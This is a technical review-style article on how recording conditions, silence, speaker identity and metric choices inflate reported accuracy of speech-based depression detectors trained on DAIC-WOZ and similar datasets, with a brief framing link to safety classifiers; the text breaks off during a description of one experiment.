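# Recording and speaker confounds in depression datasets, and their lessons for safety classifiers

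## How depression detectors are built, labelled and scored

Automatic depression detection software analyses a recording of a person talking to estimate whether they are depressed. The World Health Organization estimates that about 332 million people have depression. There is no blood test for it, and clinicians usually diagnose it with an interview and a questionnaire, which take time that health services are short of. Researchers hope software could do some of the screening. A detector may use the sound of the voice, a transcript, video of the face, or a mixture. Researchers are particularly interested in the voice because depression can make speech slower and more monotonous, and because any phone can record it.

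Published detectors often score well. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 speech studies, and the best results in those studies average 81% accuracy. These scores may not show that the programs detect depression, because a program trained on a few hundred recordings can do well by picking up anything that happens to differ between the depressed and the healthy speakers in that collection, such as the room, the microphone or the interviewer's questions. The same doubt applies to safety classifiers, which decide whether a message, a conversation or an AI model's output calls for a protective response. Their developers also often train them on small datasets whose labels rest on human judgement.

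### One interview, from the room to the verdict

Much of the field uses DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz), from the University of Southern California. According to *Sex differences in PTSD speech biomarkers assessed by virtual agent-induced conversations*, the project recruited people through Craigslist and at a veterans' facility, and held the interviews at either a university institute in Los Angeles or the veterans' site.

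The participant sits alone in a room, facing a screen that shows Ellie, an animated interviewer. Ellie appears to run by itself, but a researcher in another room chooses each line, which is why the setup is called "Wizard of Oz". *DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of available lines at 191, ranging from questions about sleep to a neutral "uh huh". According to *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, the interview begins with neutral questions to build rapport, moves to questions about symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, and ends with cool-down questions so that nobody leaves in distress. A camera and a microphone record the whole interview. The university releases the sound as ordinary audio files but, to protect privacy, replaces the video with facial measurements. Reported interview lengths range from 7 to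 35 minutes in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) and from 5 to 20 minutes elsewhere.

The label comes from the PHQ-8 (the eight-question Patient Health Questionnaire), which participants fill in before meeting Ellie. They rate how often they have had each of eight symptoms, such as low mood, loss of interest and tiredness, over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 24. Researchers usually count a score of 10 or more as depressed. The label is therefore a self-report, not a diagnosis, and this cutoff puts people who score 9 and 10 in opposite classes.

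Laboratories process the recordings differently, but the system in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It uses the times in the transcript to cut out Ellie's turns and the silences, then joins every five consecutive participant utterances into one segment. The 189 interviews yield 6,545 segments, about 35 per person. Each segment gets its speaker's label, so if someone scored 14 on the questionnaire, all of that person's segments count as depressed speech, including any about the weather.

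A classifier takes the same number of inputs every time, so the next step turns each segment into a fixed-length list of numbers. The older method is to choose the measurements by hand. A standard set, eGeMAPS, has 88 measurements, which summarise properties such as pitch, loudness and the spread of energy across frequencies. In *The Androids Corpus*, Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli use a smaller set of 32. They take these measurements in a 25-millisecond window that moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps, and their simplest system averages each one over the whole recording.

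The newer method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent a stretch of speech or text. Yeh and colleagues take theirs from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The network produces one list for each short slice of sound, and averaging the lists ("mean pooling") gives a single embedding for the segment. Training, not a person, determines what each number represents, so the embedding encodes whatever was useful for representing speech in general. That can include information about the speaker's identity and the recording equipment.

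The classifier can be as simple as a linear one, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until segments labelled "depressed" tend to score above the threshold. Developers can leave the pretrained network unchanged ("freezing" it) or train it along with the classifier ("fine-tuning" it).

Classifying segments gives a prediction for each segment, but a clinic would want one for each person. Tao and colleagues combine the predictions by majority vote in their stronger system. Others average the scores, or average the lists of numbers that represent the segments before classifying. Yeh and colleagues report accuracy per segment, whereas Ishikawa and Duke (2026) allow one decision per participant throughout *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*. It is worth checking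 which method a paper uses, because segments from the same person are not independent, and 6,545 segments can make a dataset of 189 people look large.

Detectors that work from transcripts follow the same steps with text embeddings. Some recent ones use a large language model to estimate the questionnaire answers directly from the interview transcript, without training on the dataset.

### The datasets

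Six collections recur in the literature on confounds.

| Dataset | People | Language | Setting | Label | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 | English | Interview with Ellie under human control | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 57 (30%) |
| E-DAIC | 275, including the 189 above | English | Same interview; Ellie autonomous for the 86 added people | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 86 (31%) |
| ANDROIDS | 118 | Italian | Reading a fable aloud, and an interview; laptop microphone in mental health centres | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | 64 (54%) |
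| EATD | 162 | Mandarin | Volunteers' spoken answers to prompts | Zung self-rating scale, 53 or more | 30 (19%) |
| MODMA | 52 | Mandarin | Interview, reading, describing pictures | Clinician's diagnosis | 23 (44%) |
| CMDC | 78 | Chinese | Semi-structured interview | Clinician-rated and self-report scales | 26 (33%) |

The EATD figures come from Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling's *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026), and the MODMA figures come from *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026). ANDROIDS is, on paper, the most carefully balanced of the six datasets, because Tao and colleagues chose healthy speakers whose age, gender and education matched the patients'.

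E-DAIC contains DAIC-WOZ, so anyone who trains on one and tests on the other has to remove the shared participants first, which leaves 86 people who are only in E-DAIC (Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, 2026, *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*). Even then, the training and test sets share a questionnaire, an interview format and much of the recording context.

Counts of depressed people also differ between papers that use the same data. In E-DAIC, 20 people have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more but an official label of "not depressed". *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) counts 66 depressed participants, which matches the labels, while counting by score gives 86. DAIC-WOZ has one such case, participant 409, who has a score of 10 and a label of 0 according to *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression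 Classification* (2024). This probably explains why some papers report 56 depressed people and others 57.

Both English datasets are officially divided into training, development and test sets, with 107, 35 and 47 interviews in DAIC-WOZ and 163, 56 and 56 in E-DAIC. The organisers of a public competition that used DAIC-WOZ withheld the test labels, so many papers report results on the 35 development interviews, 12 of which are with depressed people. One more error on that set lowers accuracy by almost three percentage points. The E-DAIC test set has 21 people at or above the cut-off, according to *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Missing one of them lowers accuracy by nearly two points and the share of depressed people found by nearly five.

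Much of the research on detecting depression relies on this small set of interviews. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review of language-based detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC or a dataset derived from it. The review's preprint, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), had 73 of 129. Work on speech is somewhat more varied, but Maran and colleagues still found DAIC-WOZ in 35 of their 105 studies, more than any other public dataset. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* tabulates ten studies, five of which use the DAIC family. So a peculiarity of 275 interviews could affect more than half of the published results on language, if classifiers can exploit it. Agreement among those results would not be reassuring, because they would share the peculiarity.

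### Confounds, shortcuts and leakage

Suppose that a hospital records its depressed patients on a laptop, and a university records healthy volunteers in a studio. Somebody merges the two sets of recordings and trains a classifier on them. The relations are these:

```
depression  →  voice  →  recording  →  classifier's answer
microphone  →  recording
microphone  ↔  label    (patients: laptop; volunteers: studio)
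```

The developers want the classifier to use the top line. But the microphone also affects the recording, and it is correlated with the label because of how the two institutions recruited their speakers. A classifier that detects laptop hiss will therefore label nearly every speaker correctly.

The microphone in this example is a confound, meaning something other than the illness that correlates with the label in a dataset. It can distort the results only because it both correlates with the label and affects the sound. If each institution had recorded patients and volunteers in equal proportion, the hiss would make the task harder but would not reveal the label. If the groups differed in a way that didn't affect the sound, such as the colour of their consent forms, an audio classifier could not use that difference.

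The hiss is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the developers meant to detect. One confound can create several shortcuts. If the laptop also muffled the high frequencies, filtering out the hiss would not help much, because the detector could use the muffling instead.

Leakage is a different fault, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. The simplest case comes from splitting segments at random. If a fifth of all segments go into the test data, a speaker with 35 segments will have about 28 in training and 7 in testing, and a classifier can get those 7 right by recognising the voice. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti describe less obvious ways it happens. A developer who creates artificial training examples by blending real ones may include a test participant in the blend. Using test results to choose the decision threshold or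 when to stop training also leaks the labels, even if no recordings move from the test data to the training data.

The standard protection against the voice problem is a speaker-disjoint split, in which no speaker appears in both the training and test data. This split doesn't remove confounds. In the invented example, the patients in the test set are new, but they were also recorded on the hospital's laptop, so the detector can still identify them as patients by the hiss. Researchers can therefore separate the training and test data correctly and still get a high score that has nothing to do with depression.

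### What the scores measure

All but one of the usual scores are calculated from four counts: depressed people the classifier flags, depressed people it misses, healthy people it clears, and healthy people it flags. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of depressed people flagged. Specificity is the share of healthy people cleared. Precision is the share of flagged people who are depressed.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct.
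- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). One can compute it for the depressed class and again for the healthy class. **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the two; **weighted F1** averages them in proportion to the size of each class.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random depressed person gets a higher score than a random healthy one. It needs no threshold, and 0.5 means no discrimination.
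- **Youden's J** is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

E-DAIC includes 86 depressed people and 189 healthy ones. A program that labels everyone "not depressed" is right for 189 of the 275 people, an accuracy of 69%. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0. Its F1 score is 0 for the depressed class and 0.81 for the healthy class, where precision is 0.69 and recall is 1.

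For comparison, the best model that Ishikawa and Duke tested on the same people uses transcripts and a language model's rating. It flagged 54 of the 86 depressed participants and classified 155 of the 189 others as not depressed. They report its macro-F1 and AUC, and the other values follow from those counts.

| Score | Always "not depressed" | Ishikawa and Duke's model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.76 |
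| Weighted F1 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Youden's J | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A model that finds most of the depressed people is only seven percentage points more accurate than a program that finds none. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the share of depressed people (the prevalence) falls. On EATD, a program that always answers "not depressed" reaches 81% accuracy, as high as the average best result in Maran and colleagues' review. The comparison is a little unfair to the field, because depressed people made up 46% of the average sample in that review, but it shows how little an accuracy figure means without the prevalence.

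Macro-F1 is harder to inflate, but a useless classifier can still score well above zero, as the 0.41 in the table shows. Ishikawa and Duke got a macro-F1 of exactly 0.400 from two versions of one system on CMDC, the same score a program would get by calling all 78 people healthy. Papers are also hard to compare because, as Hamza-Cherif and Settouti note, authors often write only "F1", which may mean the macro score, the weighted score or the score for the depressed class alone.

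AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so it also doesn't show how many people a model will flag or miss at the threshold it uses. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared two language models as raters of DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.81 and 0.80. But per 100 people, 30 of them depressed according to a questionnaire, one model would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the depressed, while the other would flag 80 and miss only 1. Youden's J, calculated from those counts, is 0.42 for the first model and 0.24 for the second.

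## Microphones, rooms and background noise as cues

Any recording of a voice also captures the room and the equipment. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, treat a recording as clean speech plus noise and compare the average power of the two:

```
recording = speech + noise
SNR = 10 × log10(power of speech / power of noise)
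```

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is given in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

Raising the recorder's gain, or amplification, makes the speech and the room noise louder together, so measured loudness rises while the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) stays the same. If the speaker moves away from the microphone, the voice gets weaker but the ventilation hum does not, and the SNR falls. The noise floor, the sound level that remains when nobody is talking, fills the pauses and the quieter frequencies, which affects measurements of how energy is spread across the spectrum.

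Rooms also add echo, or reverberation. According to *Automatic Quality Control and Enhancement for Voice-Based Remote Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2019), the microphone receives the voice directly and then many delayed, weaker copies of it. For *Towards robust paralinguistic assessment for real-world mobile health (mHealth) monitoring* (2023), Dineley, Carr and colleagues used three smartphones and a condenser microphone to record 42 healthy volunteers in one room with little reverberation and another with a lot. Reverberation clearly changed several of the 13 speech measurements they examined, especially those of voice quality.

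Phones and networks compress speech to save data, which discards detail. In *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, average pitch was almost the same in voicemail recordings as in direct ones. But shimmer, the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, rose from 2.64% to 6.19%, above the 3% reference limit. The handset probably contributed to the rise, along with the compression. Smartphones also gave higher shimmer than a dedicated recorder in *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* (2022), which notes that such readings could wrongly suggest an unhealthy voice.

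These effects become shortcuts when the recording conditions differ between patients and controls, as with the hospital laptop and the university studio. This can happen even at a single site, for example if a team recruits the controls a year later and uses a new microphone. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls a difference in rooms or recording conditions "a rather common scenario" in medical datasets.

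### How little noise it takes

Amiri and Kodrasi deliberately confounded diagnosis with background noise. They took clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people, then added a different noise to each group. In one version, the healthy speakers got kitchen noise and the patients got living-room noise. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

With both noises at 20 dB, a neural network classified 99.9% of the test speakers correctly. On clean versions of the same recordings, its accuracy was 54.1%, barely above chance. When the researchers put both noises into every training recording, accuracy on clean speech was 68.3%, so the network could have learned something about Parkinson's but had relied on the noise instead.

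At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, the network still did better on the noisy recordings (84.8%) than on the clean ones (77.2%). Careful recording helps, but background noise that most listeners would ignore can still inflate a score.

### Classifiers that work on silence

Researchers usually can't obtain a clean version of a real dataset, but they can run a nuisance-only baseline. They give a classifier only material that should be uninformative, such as silence, and measure how well it scores.

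Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, estimated the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in two collections of speech from healthy people and people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. The collections were meant for developing speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be useful, but other researchers had used them to test dysarthria detectors. The estimated SNR averaged 3.7 dB for controls and −7.6 dB for patients in UA-Speech, and 2.1 dB for controls and −4.0 dB for patients in TORGO.

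Schu and colleagues then trained seven kinds of classifier on the speech and, separately, on the gaps. One that used standard spectral measurements classified 81% of UA-Speech speakers correctly from speech and 100% from the gaps. In TORGO, the system that did best on the gaps scored 100% on them and 71% on speech. None of the seven did better on UA-Speech's speech than on its gaps. However, there was more audio from the gaps, with 1,323 seconds per speaker compared with 564 seconds of speech.

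The exception seemed to be wav2vec 2.0 with its weights frozen, which scored 58% on the gaps in both datasets. Schu and colleagues suggest that this model is less sensitive to noise because it was trained on noisy speech. But it scored only 55% on UA-Speech's speech, where calling everyone dysarthric would score 54%, so it had hardly learned to detect dysarthria at all. In Amiri and Kodrasi's experiment, a classifier built on frozen wav2vec 2.0 reached 98.1% on the noisy recordings and 70.3% on the clean ones, so freezing the weights does not reliably keep a classifier from using noise as a cue.

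A striking result comes from dementia research. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the recordings and got 97.2% accuracy, compared with 98.9% using only the silences. The same procedure on silences from a Mandarin dataset gave 57.3%.

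They also trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each interviewer's speech with the participant's diagnosis. It was right 83.1% of the time in the Pitt corpus and 64.1% in the Mandarin data. Interviewers may talk differently to someone with dementia, which could explain some of this accuracy but could not easily explain the silence result. Together, the two results strongly suggest that the classifiers relied on recording conditions.

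### Jouaiti and Ma's five datasets

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five clinical speech datasets. The depression dataset was E-DAIC, which they call DAIC-WOZ, with 275 interviews. They also used TORGO, with 15 speakers, and two Parkinson's disease datasets, Neurovoz, with 112 Spanish speakers, and MDVR-KCL, with 37 English speakers. The fifth, UCLASS, has 128 people who stutter and no healthy speakers, so they had their classifiers predict the recording site instead of a diagnosis.

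The classifiers received the full recording, its first second, or only the parts that speech-detection software marked as non-speech. The first second contained no detected speech in 85% of TORGO recordings and 84% of the depression interviews, but in only 10% of Neurovoz recordings. In the remaining depression interviews, the voice in the first second was often the experimenter's.

Jouaiti and Ma repeated every test on denoised audio and with three sets of inputs: ComParE, with 6,373 acoustic measurements; the 88 measurements of eGeMAPS; and wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. The classifier, made of 100 small decision trees, was the same throughout. About 80% of the speakers went into training and the rest into testing. These are the weighted F1 scores:

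| Dataset | Inputs | Raw: first second | Raw: full | Raw: silence | Denoised: first second | Denoised: full | Denoised: silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC | ComParE | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DAIC | eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DAIC | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| TORGO | ComParE | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
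| TORGO | eGeMAPS | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| UCLASS (site) | ComParE | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| UCLASS (site) | eGeMAPS | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| UCLASS (site) | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | ComParE | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
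| MDVR-KCL | eGeMAPS | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MDVR-KCL | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | ComParE | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | eGeMAPS | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Neurovoz | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The most direct result comes from UCLASS, where silence alone predicted the recording site with a score of up to 0.89. All three sets of inputs did better on silence than on the full recording. However, Jouaiti and Ma don't give the number of recordings from each site, so the score from always guessing the more common site is unknown.

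TORGO again gave high scores on silence, in line with Schu and colleagues' finding, although a fifth of its speakers is only three people. On MDVR-KCL's raw audio, by contrast, scores were between 0.46 and 0.59 on silence and between 0.74 and 0.87 on full recordings, as one would hope if the voice mattered. Neurovoz is harder to interpret because scores on silence were 0.65 to 0.71, where guessing would give about 0.5, even though everyone was recorded with the same equipment in the same environment, according to its protocol. With about 22 people in the test set, that may reflect a small recording difference, an audible sign of the illness, or partly luck.

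Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the first second of each recording and tested them on full recordings. The scores were 0.73 for TORGO, 0.75 for DAIC, 0.84 for UCLASS, 0.65 for MDVR-KCL and 0.78 for Neurovoz. They conclude that these features are unlikely to be a useful representation of speech. That conclusion is more persuasive for TORGO than for Neurovoz, where the first second usually contains speech.

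### Does the depression result show a noise shortcut?

Jouaiti and Ma give no score for a program that ignores the recording, but their counts are enough to calculate one. They list 66 of the 275 participants as depressed (other papers count more). A program that always answers "not depressed" is right about the other 209:

```
healthy class:    precision = 209/275 = 0.76, recall = 1, F1 = 0.86
depressed class:  F1 = 0
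weighted F1 = 0.76 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.66
```

Eight of the 18 DAIC scores are 0.66 or lower, and another four are between 0.67 and 0.69. Both full recordings and silence produced these low scores. With the ComParE measurements, for example, full recordings scored 0.66 and silence scored 0.67. Silence did as well as speech, but neither did better than a program with no input. A classifier that had found a strong microphone cue should have scored well on silence, as Liu and colleagues' classifier did. Most of the depression scores are therefore better evidence of a weak detector than of a noise shortcut.

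The wav2vec 2.0 scores on raw audio are all 0.74, including those for silence and the first second. That is above 0.66, but the test set has only about 55 people, of whom perhaps 13 are depressed. A classifier would score 0.74 by finding four of the 13 and wrongly flagging four of the other 42. Its accuracy would be 76%, the same as the program that flags nobody. Someone who flagged eight people at random would catch at least four depressed people about 8% of the time.

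The 0.74 could still reflect a recording cue, because it appears in the first second, before most participants have spoken, and denoising lowers it to 0.68 or 0.69. But the test set is small enough that the drop might come from only a few people, and Jouaiti and Ma report no confidence intervals. In five of the six comparisons on DAIC, the first second and the entire interview also have identical scores to two decimal places. This may be a coincidence, but the processing is worth checking, since a second of near-silence and a long conversation ought to produce different measurements.

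### Silence can contain signs of illness

A classifier that scores well on silence may have learned from the speaker rather than the room. Depressed people may pause for longer, sigh, or take more time to reply. The software that detects silence also makes mistakes. Jouaiti and Ma set theirs to accept a sound as speech only at a high level of confidence, so breaths and mumbled words could have ended up in the "silence". Liu and colleagues didn't give the classifier the length of each pause. They joined the silences together and used the first 35 seconds, which could still have contained breathing.

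The first second of an interview is less open to this objection, because the participant usually hasn't begun to answer. A better control would be a recording of the empty room before the participant enters. If a classifier can predict from that recording which participants are depressed, it must be using the place, the equipment or the time of the recording.

Researchers could also test how well a classifier does from the timing of a conversation alone by giving it only the lengths of the pauses and the delays before replies, with no sound. If adding the sound of the pauses raised the score, they would still need to find out whether the gain came from breathing or background noise, for instance by cutting out audible breaths.

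Another approach is to train and test at a single site, recording patients and controls with the same equipment during the same period. If the classifier still scores well, differences between sites can't be the reason. Amiri and Kodrasi's method is more direct, but it needs good enough recordings. It keeps each speaker's words the same, changes the background, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

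### Denoising and loudness normalisation

Cleaning the audio is the obvious remedy. Liu and colleagues, like Jouaiti and Ma, used spectral gating, which estimates a noise threshold for each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. Liu and colleagues also scaled each recording to the same maximum amplitude. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the Pitt silences and from 97.2% to 82% on full recordings. Results on the Mandarin data hardly changed, which suggests that the cleaning removed little useful speech.

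It was less successful in UCLASS. The wav2vec 2.0 score for predicting the recording site from silence fell from 0.89 to 0.66, but the score from full recordings remained at 0.85. With eGeMAPS, denoising the full recordings actually raised the site score, from 0.68 to 0.84. A noise gate can quieten the gaps between words, but it can't undo the echo or the microphone's effect on the voice itself. (The two sites' speakers may also have differed in ways that a classifier could hear.)

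Reverberation also seems to differ between groups even after dementia recordings are cleaned. ADReSSo is a denoised, volume-adjusted dataset made from the Pitt corpus for a public competition. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found no significant difference in its background noise between people with and without Alzheimer's. A measure of reverberation did differ between the two groups among the 166 training speakers, but not significantly among the 71 test speakers, a smaller sample in which the same difference would be harder to detect.

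More powerful cleaning can add its own cues. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) took recordings of four emotions and added a different background noise to each emotion. A classifier trained and tested on the clean speech was 59.3% accurate. The researchers then removed the noise with speech-enhancement neural networks and trained classifiers on the result. When the same network had cleaned the training and test data, accuracy was 75% to 76% for noise at 20 dB, and 79% to 85% for louder noise at 10 dB. The extra accuracy must have come from remnants of the noise or artefacts of the cleaning, since the speech was the same. To show that denoising has worked, researchers therefore need to measure a lower noise level and also retrain the silence-only classifier on the cleaned audio to check that it fails.

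Both of these experiments also tried adding noise instead of removing it. Amiri and Kodrasi extracted noise from the gaps in one group's recordings and mixed it into the other group's. At 20 dB, their neural network's accuracy on clean speech rose from 54.1% to 67.4%. The network still scored 76.3% on the noisy recordings, so some of the cue remained.

Loudness normalisation corrects differences in level but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio and the character of the noise unchanged, because it scales speech and noise by the same factor. Jouaiti and Ma used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, and found that the classifiers for TORGO relied most on loudness. After they scaled every recording to the same root-mean-square (RMS) level, a measure of average strength, the classifier relied instead on measurements related to vocal resonance and the shape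 of the spectrum. Its score went from 0.82 to 0.83 on full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 on silence.

Normalising the intensity of recordings may also remove a real sign of depression. *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* followed 585 people with a history of depression, who recorded themselves on smartphones every two weeks for 18 months. Their symptoms were associated with the intensity and rate of their speech.

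### Direct evidence from depression recordings

Depression researchers have long worried about recording equipment. *Automatic detection of depression in speech using Gaussian mixture modeling* (Sturim, Torres-Carrasquillo and colleagues, 2011) used a statistical method to reduce variation caused by the speaker and the recording channel. Classification improved significantly on data from 35 people in treatment over six weeks. Because the method corrected for speaker and channel together, the improvement doesn't show how much the channel mattered.

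Later work mostly tests whether detectors can cope with bad recordings. In *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech*, Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg (2016) added noise and echo to an existing depression dataset. Detectors using standard spectral features did much worse when the training and test conditions differed, while the performance of those using features designed to resist noise declined far less. In *Depression Detection from Short Utterances via Diverse Smartphones in Natural Environmental Conditions*, Huang, Epps and colleagues (2018) used recordings of 887 speakers on many kinds of phone. By selecting only clear speech and normalising the measurements, they achieved F1 scores comparable with or better than those from clean recordings made in one environment. Detectors can evidently handle varied equipment, but these studies don't establish whether depressed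 and healthy people in a standard dataset were recorded with different equipment.

The closest thing to a documented case is a warning from Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues in *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*. They point out that two earlier studies had taken each class from a different database, so the classifiers might have learned to recognise the recording environments. More generally, classifiers trained on pooled data can learn to identify the source dataset from its sound. The warning is well founded, but Alghowinem and colleagues did not measure how much the recordings contributed to the earlier results.

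There is little direct evidence for a room or device shortcut within a single depression dataset. DAIC-WOZ is a sensible place to look, because its interviews took place at two sites and E-DAIC added participants who met a different version of Ellie. Jouaiti and Ma say their study doesn't identify the source of the cues. A useful next step would be to compare noise levels and echo between the depressed and healthy participants at each site, as Schu and colleagues compared the SNR of patients and controls in the dysarthria recordings.

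## Recognising the speaker instead of the illness

Each person in DAIC-WOZ has only one label, so a classifier trained on some of a person's speech can correctly label the rest by recognising the voice, without detecting any sign of depression.

Splitting the segments at random practically guarantees that every test speaker also appears in the training data. If each of a person's 35 or so segments has a 20% chance of going into the test data, the chance that all of them do is effectively zero. The classifier can then learn 189 voices and which 56 of them are labelled "depressed", instead of learning how depressed people sound.

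*Avoiding Dominance of Speaker Features in Speech-based Depression Detection* (Zuo and Mak, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a depression detector trained on only two speakers, one depressed and one healthy, is simply a speaker identifier. With a few dozen speakers, a network can still reduce its training error by recognising people instead of detecting depression. Zuo and Mak argue that recognising people is easier to learn because the differences between speakers are more apparent in the signal.

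### Familiar and unfamiliar voices

Researchers can measure this effect by testing a model on speakers from its training data and on new speakers. Lopez-Otero, Docio-Fernandez and Garcia-Mateo made this comparison early, in *Assessing speaker independence on a speech-based depression level estimation system* (2015). Zuo and Mak report that Lopez-Otero and colleagues found a significant difference and stressed that test speakers should not appear in the training data, but offered no way to stop models from relying on who is speaking.

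Zuo and Mak repeated the comparison with a neural network trained on 77 DAIC-WOZ speakers. They tested it on 30 of those speakers and 30 new ones, using ten answers from each person, and again found a large gap between the two groups.

Zuo and Mak also showed that the problem affects training even when the test speakers are all new. Some people talked much more than others, so they contributed many more of the 11,753 segments in the official training set. A network trained on all the segments had a macro-F1 of 0.521 on the development set. Cutting the data to 4,657 segments while keeping that imbalance gave 0.537, so the additional speech from the same people had not helped. Taking about 39 segments from each person, 4,217 in total, gave 0.649. Zuo and Mak suggest that the most talkative speakers had dominated the training and that the network had learned their voices.

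The largest gap comes from Ishimaru, Okada and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Depression and Its Severity Based on Multiple Audio Features*. They represented the speech of 185 DAIC-WOZ participants as 6.6 million sets of acoustic measurements, one for every 10 milliseconds of voiced sound. They used the same model in two experiments. In the first they split the measurements at random, with 80% for training, and in the second they kept each person's measurements together.

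| | Same people in training and test | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, depressed | 94.75% | 29.90% |
| Recall, depressed | 94.53% | 24.89% |
| F1, depressed | 94.64% | 26.47% |
| F1, not depressed | 97.80% | 73.10% |
| Youden's J (calculated from the recalls) | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Depressed people contributed 29% of the frames, so flagging frames at random would have given a precision of about 29%. The model's precision on new speakers was 29.90%, so it had learned essentially nothing that applied to speakers outside its training data.

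Splitting such short frames at random makes the test especially easy. When 80% of frames go into training, there is a 96% chance that they include at least one of a test frame's immediate neighbours, 10 milliseconds away. The model could then match the test frame to another slice of the same vowel, which is even easier than recognising the voice.

Ishimaru and colleagues attribute the poor result on new speakers to two other problems. Depressed people supplied too few frames, and every frame of their speech was labelled "depressed" even though signs of depression may appear in only some frames. But both problems were also present in the random split, where the model did very well, so they can't explain the difference. The labelling problem makes the high score more suspicious, because if only some of a depressed person's speech sounds depressed, a model that detects depression should not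 flag 94.5% of the frames.

### Equal amounts of training data

Adding recordings of the test speakers to the training data usually makes the training data larger as well, and a larger training set could raise the score by itself. Yeh and colleagues designed their experiment to rule this out. They randomly divided the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants into a group of 151, with 5,117 segments, and a group of 38, with 1,428. They then divided each of the 38 people's segments into two equal parts. One part, 714 segments in all, was the test set throughout. The other was available for training:

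```
New speakers:       5,117 training segments from the 151 people
Familiar speakers:  4,403 from the 151 people + 714 from the 38 test speakers
```

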